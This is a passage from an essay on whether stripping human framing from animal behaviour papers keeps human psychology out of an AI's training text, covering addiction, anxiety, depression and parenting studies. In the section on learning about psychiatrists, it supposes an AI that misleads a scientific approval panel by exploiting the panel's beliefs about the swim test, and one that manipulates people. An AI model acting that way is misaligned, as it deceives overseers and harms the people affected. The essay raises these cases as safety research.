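| Many species take drugs, but it is unclear whether any besides humans become addicted | 32 | Other text | Framing |
| The rats' behaviors resemble three diagnostic criteria | 10 | Other text | Framing |
| These behaviors appear over time in rats trained to take cocaine | 14 | Other text | Other text |
| "As in humans" | 3 | Framing | Framing |
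| Few of the subjects show the behaviors, which predict relapse | 22 | Other text | Other text |
| The findings will help researchers to understand and treat addiction | 15 | Framing | Framing |

Framing makes up 18 words (19 percent) on the strict count and 60 (about 63 percent) on the broad one. Most of the difference comes from the opening sentence, which is about what scientists know of other species but presupposes that humans become addicted.

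Most of the explicit human psychology is in the phrase "as in humans", which connects a result about rats to two background facts about people: only a small proportion of cocaine users become addicted, and those who do are likely to relapse. An AI would learn almost nothing from the closing promise of better treatment, though it is five times as long as the phrase. A program that looked only for whole sentences about people could easily miss the two facts while removing the promise.

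Index headings would be no help here. PubMed's indexers gave the paper the heading "Humans", although all its subjects were rats.

With the framing removed, the main content of the paper would be roughly this:

For about three months, rats could poke their noses into a hole to get infusions of cocaine. The researchers measured how often each rat poked while a signal showed that no cocaine was available, how many times it would poke for one infusion, and how many infusions the rat took when they came with foot shocks. Some rats' scores rose over time and others' did not. Seventeen percent of the rats scored high on all three measures. The rats that poked most for cocaine after five days without it also scored higher on these measures.

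This paraphrase also replaces the paper's borrowed vocabulary. A stripped paper would still contain "addiction-like", "relapse" and "withdrawal" unless an editor changed them separately.

### The human diagnosis in the design

The paraphrase doesn't mention people, illness or doctors, but a psychiatrist would immediately recognize the diagnosis. Deroche-Gamonet and Piazza (2014), in *Psychobiology of cocaine addiction*, describe the model as an operational translation of the main features of the disease, so the model still reflects those features when the sentence explaining the translation is deleted.

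The choice of measures preserves part of the diagnosis, and the way they are grouped preserves more. The researchers scored behaviors that psychiatrists ask patients about, rather than grooming, sleeping or exploring. Under DSM-IV, a psychiatrist diagnosed dependence when a person met at least three of seven criteria within a year. The researchers likewise counted how many criteria each rat met, and later papers compare "0crit" rats with "3crit" rats. A reader of the stripped paper therefore still learns that inability to leave a drug alone, unusual effort to get it and persistence despite harm belong together as signs of one condition.

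A capable system that knew nothing about people would have to work out why this research matters. Wild rats don't inject cocaine, the experiment takes surgery and months of work, and the same measures appear in paper after paper, for alcohol as well as cocaine. From this, the system could reasonably guess that the experimenters' own species has trouble with these drugs, and that the trouble looks like the three measures. That guess would be right and would help predict what people call addiction, but the system would learn much less about which people become addicted, how addiction feels to them, or what helps them stop.

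A single sentence in another paper could confirm the guess. *Cell type-specific multi-omics analysis of cocaine use disorder in the human caudate* (2025) examines brain tissue from people with cocaine use disorder and checks the findings in rats. Five of the rats met all three criteria, six met none and six had never had cocaine. The methods section includes a remark that the three measures follow the criteria for diagnosing people. A filter that cut only introductions and conclusions would leave this remark in, and a system that read it could then interpret every other paper that uses the same rat model. The results from human tissue would also remain after the framing was removed.

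To hide the diagnosis, an editor would have to report the three measures separately, delete the number of criteria met, and omit one of the main findings, that the same rats tend to score high on all three. The paper's framing contains two facts about cocaine users, but its design seems to teach about as much human psychology because it outlines how psychiatrists recognize addiction. A cautious developer would do better to leave the paper out than to trim it.

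### A companion or a drug

The three-criteria experiment offered rats cocaine or nothing. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Venniro, Zhang and colleagues also offered rats access to another rat. As *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes, the rats first lived in pairs. One rat in each pair became the drug taker and the other its social partner. The drug taker learned to respond for access to its partner, then had to choose between the partner and a drug infusion.

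*Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, describes an experiment there in which rats gave up both drugs for company. Venniro and colleagues found this in males and females, at different drug doses, and even in rats with high addiction scores on a model based on DSM-IV. Delaying access to the partner weakened the effect. After a period of choosing company, the rats also did not show the increase in methamphetamine seeking that researchers call "incubation of craving". The word "craving" is borrowed from descriptions of people, who can report what they crave, whereas experimenters can only count a rat's responses.

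The abstract begins with the complaint that neuroscience has done little for addicted people and ends with support for treatments based on social contact. Without those statements, a reader who knew nothing about people could conclude that a rat can prefer company to a drug, even if it has a high addiction score. The design gives fewer hints about humans than the three-criteria model does, because a zoologist with no interest in medicine might also ask how much a social animal values company.

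*What does a dollar mean to you?*, a 2025 paper on treating addiction, links findings like this one to people. It cites a later rat experiment by Venniro's group to support adding social rewards to programs that pay people to stay off drugs. A developer would presumably exclude that paper because it is about patients. But a system could also try to make the link using general biology, and newer research gives it more evidence. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026), researchers tested whether access to young rats could suppress cocaine and heroin seeking, and traced the competition between the two rewards to dopamine neurons, which humans also have.

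*Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* found that rats almost always chose alcohol over a companion, whether the companion was a cagemate or a stranger. Another group independently found the same thing at about the same time. The researchers had no firm explanation, though they noted that the drug entered the body by a different route than in earlier studies. An AI that had concluded that mammals prefer company to drugs would be wrong about rats and alcohol, even before it made any predictions about people.

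Sometimes the framing and the animal data support the same conclusion. *The positive reinforcing effects of cocaine and opposite-sex social contact*, a rat paper, opens with the fact that drug use among friends and family is one of the best predictors of a person's own drug use. A filter should remove sentences like this. But the same introduction reports that laboratory animals take more of a drug when a partner is taking it, and less when the partner abstains. The filter would keep this statement, and a system that applied it to people would recover much of the deleted fact.

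### The dispute over what rats show about addicted people

Addiction researchers disagree about how often inferences like these would be right. Field and Kersbergen (2019) argue in *Are animal models of addiction useful?* that animal models have misled scientists about human addiction. They accept that the models have had successes such as varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking that researchers first tested in rodents. But many other drugs failed. For example, aripiprazole reduced cocaine self-administration in animals, but in human trials it did no better than a placebo or led to more drug use.

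Many addicted people stop using drugs when someone pays them to, and most eventually recover, often without treatment. These facts challenge the view that addiction is a loss of control, which researchers came to hold after watching rats accept shocks for cocaine. The rats may also have looked compulsive because they had no alternative to the drug. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine to sweetened water.

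This objection is strong against the older experiments, but some of the best evidence for it comes from rats, so it also partly supports animal research. Field and Kersbergen welcome the newer choice experiments but doubt that any animal model can capture what makes human addiction distinctive. At least three diagnostic criteria depend on what a person reports: craving, taking more than intended, and wanting to stop but failing. As far as anyone can tell, a rat that takes cocaine despite a shock hasn't resolved to stop. Rats also can't form expectations about a drug from advertising or friends' stories, or recover by talking with a therapist.

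In *The relevance of animal models of addiction*, Deroche (2019) replied that such doubts apply to most animal models of higher brain functions, and that debating them helps improve the models. Perry and Lawrence (2020) titled their reply *An imperfect model is still useful*. Both points are consistent with the older models having exaggerated compulsion.

If Field and Kersbergen are right, a system that learned about addiction only from stripped three-criteria papers would underestimate how readily people respond to other rewards. Adding the choice experiments to its training text would correct some of that error and so increase leakage. But their criticism does little to reduce what the system could learn from the design, because the three measures reflect how psychiatrists define addiction even if no rat has ever been addicted. The measures do leave out the wish to stop, which some researchers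 consider the core of the condition.

Better animal models may make it harder to filter out information about people. Venniro, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *Improving translation of animal models of addiction and relapse by reverse translation*, report that researchers are building more features of human addiction into their experiments, including a choice between drugs and other rewards. Each addition makes the results more relevant to patients, but also leaves more information about people in the methods section.

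## Anxiety and depression: mazes and swimming tests

The standard rodent tests for anxiety and depression look easier to strip of statements about humans than the addiction experiments, because neither is modeled on a diagnosis. The anxiety test uses a raised platform shaped like a plus sign, and the depression test uses a cylinder of water. Scientists connected both tests to people mainly by giving the animals psychiatric drugs, then named the animals' behavior after the conditions those drugs treat. An editor can easily change the names, but can't remove the drugs without leaving out part of the experiments.

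### The elevated plus maze

Rats and mice avoid heights and open spaces, but they also explore. The elevated plus maze sets these tendencies against each other. Two of its four arms have walls and the other two don't. *Aromatic Bromination Abolishes the Psychomotor Features and Pro-social Responses of MDMA*, a rat study of a chemical relative of ecstasy, describes a typical version. Each arm is 50 centimeters long and 10 wide, and the maze stands 70 centimeters above the floor. The experimenter puts a rat in the center and watches for five minutes, timing its stay in each kind of arm and counting an entry whenever all four paws are inside. The main score is a percentage:

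open-arm time = 100 × seconds in open arms / (seconds in open arms + seconds in closed arms)

Pellow and colleagues presented the rat version in 1985 as a test of anxiety. A rat can't report whether it is anxious, so researchers checked the score against drugs with known or expected effects on anxiety. In *Anxiolytic and anxiogenic drug effects on exploratory activity in an elevated plus-maze*, Pellow and File (1986) tested newer compounds, and two that they expected to reduce anxiety raised the share of time rats spent in the open arms. Lister adapted the maze for mice in 1987. *The use of a plus-maze to measure anxiety in the mouse* reports that the tranquilizer chlordiazepoxide, the sedative pentobarbital and alcohol all increased open-arm time, while a large dose of caffeine reduced it.

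The score is taken to measure anxiety because drugs that calm people raise it in rodents. But these drugs have other effects in people, and a mouse might stay in the open because it is restless. Lister used factor analysis, which finds groups of measures that rise and fall together, and obtained three groups. The method does not show what each group represents, so Lister had to decide that one was "anxiety" and the others exploration and movement.

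### One result in seconds

*Effect of Morus alba L. (mulberry) leaves on anxiety in mice* provides a typical result. In the usual vocabulary, a high dose of mulberry extract reduced anxiety-like behavior about as much as diazepam, the drug in Valium. The measurements were these, with percentages calculated from the seconds:

| Injection | Open arms | Closed arms | Open-arm time |
|---|---|---|---|
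| No drug | 30.8 s | 243.5 s | 11% |
| Diazepam, 1 mg/kg | 107.0 s | 169.0 s | 39% |
| Mulberry extract, 200 mg/kg | 117.0 s | 177.2 s | 40% |

In a stripped and translated version, mice on the extract spent 117 seconds on the arms without walls, mice on diazepam spent 107, and untreated mice spent 31. This removes the word "anxiety" and also a value judgment, because "reduced anxiety" sounds like an improvement. The numbers don't show that 117 seconds is better than 31. A mouse that stays longer on the open arms might have lost some useful caution, or it might just be more active. The mice on diazepam entered arms about 30 times in all, compared with 23 for the untreated mice.

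The translation keeps the drug's name, diazepam. A system that has read any pharmacology will probably know that doctors prescribe diazepam for anxiety, and one sentence saying so is enough to explain the whole table. Even without that sentence, the repeated choice of diazepam for comparison is a clue, like the repeated measures in the addiction papers. *Neuropharmacological Validation of Clinopodium pulchellum (Panizara)*, a 2026 mouse study of a plant oil, still uses it as the reference drug.

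An editor could replace the compound's name with "compound A", but then nobody could repeat the experiment or compare it with others. Giving only the chemical structure would avoid this problem, but a system trained on chemistry could look up the structure as easily as the name.

Deleting the framing still removes information that the drug names can't replace. An abstract on the painkiller oxycodone, indexed alongside *Sex differences in the elevated plus-maze test and large open field test*, begins by stating that people with an anxiety disorder are more likely than others to misuse the drug. It then suggests that they may take it to feel calmer, and reports that it increased rats' open-arm time. Without the opening, an AI could still arrive at the suggestion by comparing oxycodone with diazepam, but it couldn't learn who is more likely to misuse the drug, because no rat experiment contains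 that fact.

### The forced swim test

Porsolt and two colleagues introduced the forced swim test in 1977. *From Struggling (With) Screening Tests to Mouse Models of Depression‐Relevant Neurobehavioral States* (Pryce, 2026) describes the original procedure. The experimenter puts a rat in a cylinder of water it can't escape for 15 minutes, and again for 5 minutes the next day. The rat swims vigorously at first, then floats, moving only enough to keep its head above water. The score is the time it spends immobile in the second session. Mice usually have a single 6-minute session.

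Between the two sessions the rats received three doses of a drug. Doctors then had two established classes of antidepressant, and drugs from both classes shortened the time that rats spent floating, with larger doses having more effect. *Behavioural despair in rats* (1978) extended the list of treatments:

- Electroconvulsive shock, which psychiatrists use when other treatments for depression fail, also reduced immobility.
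- Anti-anxiety drugs made no difference, and major tranquilizers increased it.
- Stimulants reduced it, but only at doses that made the rats more active in general. Antidepressants worked at doses that otherwise made rats less active.

The paper concluded that immobility reflects "a state of lowered mood in the rat". The drug results show only that the test can identify the antidepressants of the 1970s, which is useful to a drug company regardless of what the rat feels. Pryce complains that the original paper mixed a drug test with a guess about despair, and that other scientists repeated the guess until people accepted it as fact.

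Critics offered a simpler explanation early on. *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor* recounts that Hawkins and colleagues accepted the test as a way to screen drugs but thought floating rats were saving energy. The rats also defecated less on the second day, which Hawkins took as a sign that they were less afraid after their earlier rescue. Porsolt replied that the procedure was "not a model for depression in the rat" but maintained that it reflected some aspects of depressed mood.

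*Forced swim stressor*, a later review, adds that floating rats were less likely to sink than swimming ones, so floating may help them survive. It also cites an experiment in which rats floated just as much when they had a way out, and treats this as evidence against the idea that floating shows despair. That evidence seems weak, since an animal that had given up might ignore an exit too.

Timing is another problem. Antidepressants make rodents struggle longer right away, but patients need a week or two of treatment before they improve, and some never do.

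Rodents can learn that their actions make no difference, but showing this takes a better experiment. Pryce describes one that uses pairs of mice. In each pair, one mouse can end a mild shock by moving to the other side of the box, while the other receives a shock of the same length whatever it does. When both can later escape, the second mouse escapes less often. It has learned something accurate about its earlier situation, so Pryce regards its behavior as adaptive rather than depressed.

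### The "-like" suffix and the meaning of fear

Researchers often add "-like" to the name of a human condition to show that they aren't diagnosing the animal. *The protective effects of melatonin on physical performance, cognitive and behavioral changes*, a 2026 study of overtrained rats, interprets more time spent immobile as increased "depression-like behavior". Walf and Frye (2007), in *The use of the elevated plus maze as an assay*, use "anxiety-related". These terms are more careful than "depressed" and "anxious", but they still link a rodent's movements to a human condition. The suffix probably makes little difference to a system that learns from which words occur together, because "depression-like" appears near the same drugs and disorders as "depression".

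Researchers can describe how animals behave in these tests without borrowing the language of human depression. In 1985 Steru and colleagues introduced the tail suspension test, in which a mouse hangs by its tail for six minutes and alternates between struggling and hanging still. As Pryce points out, they called these behaviors "searching" and "waiting". Later researchers reinterpreted the waiting as depression-like.

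In *Coming to terms with fear*, LeDoux (2014) argued against a similar naming habit that he had helped to spread. After a rat hears a tone before a mild electric shock a few times, the tone alone makes it freeze. Scientists call this "fear conditioning" and the brain circuits involved the "fear system". LeDoux thinks these names lead people to confuse a defensive response with a conscious feeling.

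His main evidence comes from people, who can report what they feel. People can react bodily to threats that appear too briefly to notice, without any feeling they can identify. Damage to the amygdala, a brain region central to these reactions, prevents people from acquiring the conditioned response but leaves their conscious memory of the training intact. One woman whose amygdala was damaged on both sides could still feel afraid. If the response and the feeling can each occur without the other in humans, freezing can't show that a rat is afraid. LeDoux thinks science can't settle whether animals have feelings, and he proposes keeping "fear" for the feeling and calling the procedure "threat conditioning".

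LeDoux also asked several researchers who had built the field what they had meant by "fear". Rescorla, Overmier, Levis and Fanselow replied that they used the word for a relation between observable events, such as a history of shocks and the freezing that follows, and had never meant a conscious feeling. Fanselow also argued that scientific definitions "should replace the layman's informal view". Physicists did much the same with "force" and "work", so this ambition isn't unreasonable. LeDoux answers that readers outside the field don't know the special definition and assume the ordinary one. The argument continued after 2014, and Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear* describes it as a vigorous debate.

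Which side is right about an AI depends on what else the AI has read. An AI that had read only rat papers would give "fear" roughly the meaning Fanselow wants, but one that had also read a few novels would be in the position of LeDoux's lay reader. Replacing "fear" with "defensive response" would weaken the connection to human fear without losing any measurements. It wouldn't remove the human psychology from LeDoux's own article, which relies on studies of people and probably contains more of it than most of the papers whose wording it criticizes.

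### What funders and regulators accept

In 2019 the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) issued a notice to scientists about animal models. The accompanying director's message, *A Hypothesis-Based Approach*, argued that no animal truly reproduces a psychiatric disorder and that researchers can only approximate one. NIMH wanted experiments that tested a specific hypothesis about the brain, and no longer wanted projects that aimed to show that an animal resembled a patient.

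The message singled out the forced swim and tail suspension tests. According to the message, they had largely failed to reveal brain mechanisms that carry over to people, and their response to drugs was not specific enough. In The Scientist's *Forced-Swim Test Criticized as Uninformative, Cruel*, Joshua Gordon, the institute's director, said the institute had discouraged their use as models of depression "for some time". Other scientists worried about the future of animal work in general. In *The critical importance of basic animal research for neuropsychiatric disorders*, Bale, Abel and colleagues (2019) defended such work at a time when most large drug companies were closing their neuroscience programs.

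British policy has since become much stricter. The UK government's *Replacing animals in science strategy* (2025) aims to phase out animal experiments in all but exceptional circumstances. According to a summary by the Alliance for Human Relevant Science (2025), which supports the change, the government will issue no new licenses for the forced swim test, and existing ones will expire by 2028.

In the United States the pressure comes through funding. The 2026 funding bill steers federal money away from both tests, according to *Congress Urges NIH on Forced Swim Tests and Cephalopod Oversight* (Physicians Committee, 2026). The Physicians Committee (2026), which campaigns against the tests, was still urging the NIH in March 2026 to carry out the bill's instruction.

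Switzerland still allows the test. Libertatea's *„Cel mai crud experiment pe animale din lume” provoacă scandal*, a Romanian newspaper report from June 2026, says that a member of parliament has proposed a ban and that universities in Lausanne and Zurich still use the test. Several drug companies, including Roche and Pfizer, have stopped using it.

A ban would reduce the number of new swim test papers, but an AI could still read decades of old ones. Papers that use replacement tests may also contain more accurate human psychology. Pryce, a researcher in Zurich, prefers a model in which a mouse lives for 15 days beside aggressive mice that attack it briefly each day. Afterward it freezes more than other mice when it hears a tone that signals a shock. Pryce chose this kind of stress because long and uncontrollable social stress makes depression more likely in people, and he measures freezing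 because depressed patients often react too strongly to threats. A stripped paper would therefore still partly convey both facts through its human-derived design.

### Learning about depression and learning about psychiatrists

If the critics are right that a floating rat has nothing in common with a person in despair, an AI that accepted the despair interpretation would learn nothing true about depression from it. But it could still learn that the scientists think of hopelessness when they see a motionless animal.

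If the swim test is misleading, papers that use it can't help a system predict whether a man who has stopped applying for jobs still wants one. They might still help it predict whether a psychiatrist who hears about him will suspect that he has lost hope. Both are predictions about people, so an improvement in either counts as leakage, even if the extrapolation from animals is false.

The swim test papers show several beliefs and concerns of this kind. In the 1978 experiments, drugs are grouped into antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs, tranquilizers and stimulants, which shows in outline how doctors classify troubled moods. The drug names show what patients take. The amount of research on the subject suggests that low mood worries people. Methods sections also often mention an ethics committee, from which a system can learn that people object to some ways of treating animals. Most of this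 would remain in a stripped paper.

An AI can also learn true facts about human psychology from a paper that doesn't reveal any beliefs. A mouse experiment might show how a certain kind of stress makes mammals, including people, stop resisting, even if nobody had suspected it. An AI could use that fact to influence someone who had no opinion on the matter. This is close to the manipulation that Skladany fears.

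Beliefs and concerns matter more for deceiving the people who check a system's work, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's first worry. An AI might design antidepressants for a panel of scientists to approve. If it knows that the panel takes less floating as a sign of relief, it can propose a drug that keeps rats swimming and say that it reduces despair, even though the drug may do nothing for patients. The AI doesn't need to understand depression, just as someone selling a worthless remedy doesn't need to understand the disease, only what customers fear and what they expect a cure to look like.

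A filter would miss this risk if it removed only well-supported facts about people, or if it kept false claims because they teach nothing about depression. The information in the swim test and maze papers is fairly crude, though. They repeat the same few conditions and drugs many times, and they offer little help in persuading a particular person. A developer could reduce the leakage with little effort by replacing words borrowed from human psychology with times in seconds and descriptions of movement. To reduce it further, the developer would have to leave out studies that use psychiatric drugs as a standard of comparison, but could keep those that compare, for instance, male and female rats in the maze. That would remove much of what the two tests have taught scientists about drugs.

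## Parenting: maternal care in rats and pair bonds in voles

Papers on how animals raise their young and bond with their mates lack most of the features that made it hard to remove the human framing from the addiction and anxiety papers. The experimenters don't base their experiments on a diagnosis or use psychiatric drugs as a standard, and they often measure what rats, mice and voles do naturally. One of the best-known papers in the field doesn't discuss people at all, which makes it a good test of the premise that animal data contain little information about human psychology once the framing is gone.

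### Licking, grooming and stress hormones

A mother rat looks after her pups in bouts, when she licks, grooms and nurses them, sometimes with her back arched. Some mothers do much more licking and arched-back nursing than others, and these differences are stable over the first week after birth. Michael Meaney's group at McGill University compared the grown offspring of high-licking and low-licking mothers.

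When a rat is stressed, its brain signals its adrenal glands to release the hormone corticosterone. Receptors in the hippocampus, a brain region, detect the hormone and help shut off its release. Liu and colleagues reported in 1997 that the offspring of high-licking mothers had more of these receptors, and that stress raised their corticosterone levels less.

A mother gives her pups genes as well as care, so this comparison can't show that licking caused the difference. To separate the two, the group swapped newborn pups between mothers, a method called *cross-fostering*. Pups born to low-licking mothers but raised by high-licking ones grew up to resemble the high-licking mothers' own offspring, and the reverse was also true.

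Weaver and colleagues (2004), in *Epigenetic programming by maternal behavior*, then asked how one week of licking could have a lifelong effect. They studied DNA methylation, in which cells attach small chemical tags to DNA, often making a nearby gene less active. In the stretch of DNA that controls the receptor gene in the hippocampus, they found one site that nearly always carried a tag in the offspring of low-licking mothers and rarely did in the offspring of high-licking mothers. When they swapped pups within 12 hours of birth, the tags matched the mother that raised the pup.

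The timing was also consistent with an effect of maternal care. Neither group had tags at this site just before birth, but both had them a day after. By the sixth day, the pups of high-licking mothers had mostly lost theirs, and the difference between the groups was still there at 90 days, when the rats were adults.

In the last experiment, the researchers infused a drug that loosens the packaging of DNA into the brains of adult rats, once a day for a week. Offspring of low-licking mothers lost many of the tags and made more receptors. The researchers also held rats in a plastic restrainer for 20 minutes and took blood samples for an hour and a half. The treated offspring of low-licking mothers had hormone levels like those of rats with high-licking mothers. The samples were small, with ten rats per group for the hormone test and four or five for the DNA analysis.

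Other rat studies have mixed results. *Epigenetic alterations following early postnatal stress*, a review, cites an experiment by Daniels and colleagues that separated pups from their mothers and found no difference in tags on the same stretch of DNA. This doesn't directly contradict the McGill result, because they used another strain of rat and separation isn't the same as infrequent licking. *Adult hippocampal glucocorticoid receptor expression and dentate synaptic plasticity* (2012) reports that the number of receptors in adult rats was related to how much care each had received as a pup, which supports part of the McGill result.

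### A famous paper with almost no framing

Weaver and colleagues placed their work among studies of "organisms ranging from plants to mammals", and their discussion mentions insects and reptiles but not people. The text contains essentially no human framing. The only hints of it are at the end, where they thank a charity that funds research on schizophrenia and mood disorders in the acknowledgments, and cite a paper with "animal-human parallels" in its title.

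Other writers soon added the human framing that the paper lacked. Constans began *Parentage has effects outside the genome*, a news item about the paper, with "Mothering, good or bad, sticks with an individual". *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*, a later account of the research, calls the rats "good moms" and "bad moms". Meaney's group also mentioned people in other papers. Cameron, Del Corpo and colleagues (2008) began the abstract of *Maternal Programming of Sexual Behavior and Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Gonadal Function in the Female Rat* by noting that differences in parental care predict when people reach puberty, whether they have sex as teenagers, and when they first become pregnant.

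An editor could delete that sentence from the 2008 paper, but the 2004 paper has no comparable sentence and little vocabulary to translate into neutral terms. "Anxiety-like" can be replaced with a measurement in seconds, but a female rat with pups is a mother, and no more neutral word is accurate. The word still connects her to human mothers, which is why the Cardiff researchers had to class press releases about "a pregnant mother" as implicitly human.

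A reader who knew nothing about people would learn only about rats from the 2004 paper, as the premise predicts, but the premise fails if the reader also has a biology textbook.

### The bridging argument

The inference from rats to people takes four steps:

1. Rats that received little licking as pups respond more strongly to stress as adults, and cross-fostering shows that this depends on who raised them.
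2. Rats and people are both mammals, and both use receptors in the hippocampus to control their stress hormones.
3. When two species share a system, a cause that alters it in one often has a similar effect in the other.
4. People who received little care as infants therefore probably respond more strongly to stress as adults.

The first step comes from a stripped paper, and the second is in any good anatomy or physiology textbook. A system could find the third in a book on evolution, or infer it from the fact that drug companies test medicines on animals. None of these sources needs to mention human childhood, so all of them could pass a filter that removes human psychology. Only the conclusion is about human psychology, and the system can infer it from the three steps without having read it.

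The third step is the weakest, because "often" allows many exceptions. But the second and third steps don't mention licking, so they apply equally well to other findings about mammals. A system that learns them once can try them on every rat, mouse and vole paper in its training text.

### Carrying the rat finding to human brains

Scientists at McGill made almost the same inference, then tested it. In *Epigenetic regulation of the glucocorticoid receptor in human brain*, McGowan, Sasaki and colleagues (2009) studied the human counterpart of the stretch of rat DNA from the 2004 experiments. They connected the rat work to humans through a similarity between the two DNA sequences, which an AI system could find in a genetics database.

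They examined hippocampus tissue from 36 men who had died. Twelve had died by suicide after abuse or severe neglect in childhood. Of the other 24, who had no such history, twelve had died by suicide and twelve had died suddenly from other causes. The first group had more tags on the DNA, and their receptor gene was less active. The other two groups did not differ from each other, which suggests that the change is associated with childhood abuse rather than with suicide.

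McGowan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no tissue from men who had suffered abuse and died from other causes, so they couldn't tell whether abuse alone is associated with the change. Abuse also isn't the human equivalent of infrequent licking. The low-licking mothers were at the low end of the normal range, whereas the men in the first group had experienced sexual contact, severe violence or severe neglect.

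Later human studies only partly agree:

- Labonté and colleagues compared similar groups. According to *A systematic review of childhood maltreatment and DNA methylation*, they found no overall difference in tags in the hippocampus, and fewer tags in the abused group at one of the sites where cells can begin reading the gene.
- *Epigenomic mediation after adverse childhood experiences* covers nine studies of childhood maltreatment and this gene. Several found more tags after maltreatment, but two studies by the same researchers had contrasting results.
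- Amador-Segovia, Ramos-Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *NR3C1 Exon 1F Promoter Methylation and mRNA Expression*, compared tissue from the prefrontal cortex of 13 people who had died by suicide and 13 who had died in other ways. They expected more tags and lower gene activity in the first group. They found more tags, but *higher* gene activity.

None of these studies exactly repeats the 2009 study, because they measured different parts of the gene or brain, and the 2026 one did not group people by childhood history. Together they still leave its molecular explanation in doubt. Reviews don't always convey that doubt. *Science with Seymour Levine*, published in 2026, has a passage on maternal care that is about rats and their pups, except where it mentions that scientists can measure the chemical traces of early care "also in the human brain". A developer who kept the review as animal science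 would also keep this bridging statement.

For leakage, the molecular explanation matters less than the broad conclusion about people. McGowan and colleagues cite separate human research showing that childhood abuse alters hormone responses to stress and increases the risk of suicide. A system that reasoned from rats to people would therefore be roughly right that bad early care affects how adults handle stress, even if it was wrong about the DNA. The broad conclusion is also more useful for predicting a person's behavior, because tissue from their hippocampus is rarely available to test.

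### Mouse fathers and vole couples

The same inference from animals to humans can lead to much worse predictions. Male mice usually attack pups if they have never mated, but males that have mated care for pups from about the time their own are due until those pups are weaned. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) traced this care to a small group of brain cells that make a signaling molecule called galanin.

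The researchers first used a virus to kill many of these cells. Only 2 of 14 mated males that lost more than half of them cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 littermates that received the same virus but lacked the added gene that makes it kill the cells. Some females that had never mated began to attack pups after losing the cells. Killing another type of cell in the same region did not change how males treated pups. The researchers then used light to switch on the galanin cells in unmated males. These males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without the light but did not attack in 16 of 18 trials with it, and many groomed the pups.

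In a bridging statement that doesn't mention humans, the paper by Catherine Dulac's team describes parental behavior as a defining feature of mammals, "presumably regulated by evolutionarily conserved neural circuits". A filter for sentences about people would probably keep it. Press coverage was less careful about naming the species. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015) quotes Dulac as saying there are "circuits in the male brain that underlie parental behavior".

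In a later experiment, reported in *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation*, the hormone prolactin excited 11 of 13 galanin cells recorded in male mice. Women produce prolactin when they breastfeed, according to medical textbooks. A system could guess from these facts that prolactin affects how people treat babies, without reading anything about human parents' behavior.

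Research on prairie voles shows how such a guess can go wrong. These small North American rodents form *pair bonds*, long-term attachments to a particular mate. Experimenters measure the bond by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, females that received the hormone oxytocin in the brain came to prefer a partner, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this preference. Montane voles, a related species, don't form pair bonds, and their oxytocin receptors are concentrated in different parts of the brain. People have oxytocin too, so the comparison suggests that human attachment depends on it.

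Berendzen and colleagues (2023) then studied prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors. Both males and females still formed pair bonds, so bonding can happen without the receptor. Oxytocin may still play a part in ordinary voles, because animals that lack the receptor from the start of life may develop another way to bond, while a drug given to an adult leaves no time for that. A system trained only on the older papers would be too confident that vole bonding depends on oxytocin, and would carry that mistake into any prediction it made about people. Newer papers wouldn't necessarily correct it. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, another 2026 review, still describes vole bonding as relying on oxytocin.

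The simpler finding, that a vole prefers its partner to a stranger, held up, and it is closer to what a developer would want to hide. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, a vole paper, describes relationships in its introduction as central to human well-being, reports that a lack of social contact contributes to anxiety, depression and self-harm, and calls voles monogamous "similarly to humans". Removing those sentences would remove facts about lonely people, but the paper would still define a pair bond partly by the distress voles show when experimenters separate them from their partners. A system could apply that to people by the same four steps as before.

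### What this means for stripping papers one at a time

An editor who strips statements about humans from a single paper can tell whether any remain, but not what a system could infer about people from the paper, because that depends on the rest of its training text.

Bridging statements are also harder to remove effectively than human background facts. Suppose that 1,000 animal papers each contain a different fact about people, and a filter catches 99 percent of them. Ten facts remain, so the filter has removed almost all of what those sentences could teach. Now suppose that the papers all contain the same bridging statement instead, that rats and people have similar stress systems. The filter again removes 99 percent of the sentences, but an AI needs only one of the remaining ten to apply every rat result in the collection to people.

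Even a perfect filter for animal papers wouldn't remove the link between animals and humans, because the system could learn it from texts on anatomy, evolution, genetics or medicine. A developer could remove those texts too, but the system would then be much less useful for biology. It might still infer the link, since experiments have found that language models can sometimes infer facts that researchers removed from their training text. It would be easier to remove the animal findings themselves.

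That means choosing papers by topic as well as editing their sentences. A rough test is to put "people" in place of the animal in a paper's main finding and ask what a reader would learn if the new sentence were true. Here are four examples:

| Animal finding | Same finding about people | True of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Rats that received little licking respond more strongly to stress as adults | People who received little care respond more strongly to stress as adults | Roughly, judging by studies of abuse |
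| Unmated male mice usually attack pups | Childless men usually attack babies | No |
| Prairie voles prefer a partner to a stranger | People prefer a partner to a stranger | Usually |
| Voles without oxytocin receptors still form bonds | People without oxytocin receptors would still form bonds | Unknown |

A developer who wants to hide from an AI how people respond to neglect or separation would leave out the papers on licking and pair bonds, whether or not they make statements about humans. The paper on galanin cells could probably stay, because its claim about childless men would make the AI worse at predicting people, and a fact about particular brain cells is hard to use to influence someone without operating on their brain.

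A system with no other information about people would have trouble determining which of the four sentences to rely on, but research on other animals could help. Wu and colleagues point out that even closely related species differ greatly in how fathers treat their young, from devoted care to neglect and attack. This variation is a good reason not to expect men to behave like male mice. More animal research can therefore make inferences from animals to people more reliable by showing which traits vary between species.

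### What shared biology leaves out

The main argument for keeping these papers is that the brain circuits people share with other animals are little help in predicting what a particular person will believe or do. A brain system that helps mothers care for their young doesn't determine whether a woman wants children, how strict she will be with them, or what she thinks about schools. People also learn from language, religion, laws and other people, none of which are part of a rat's upbringing.

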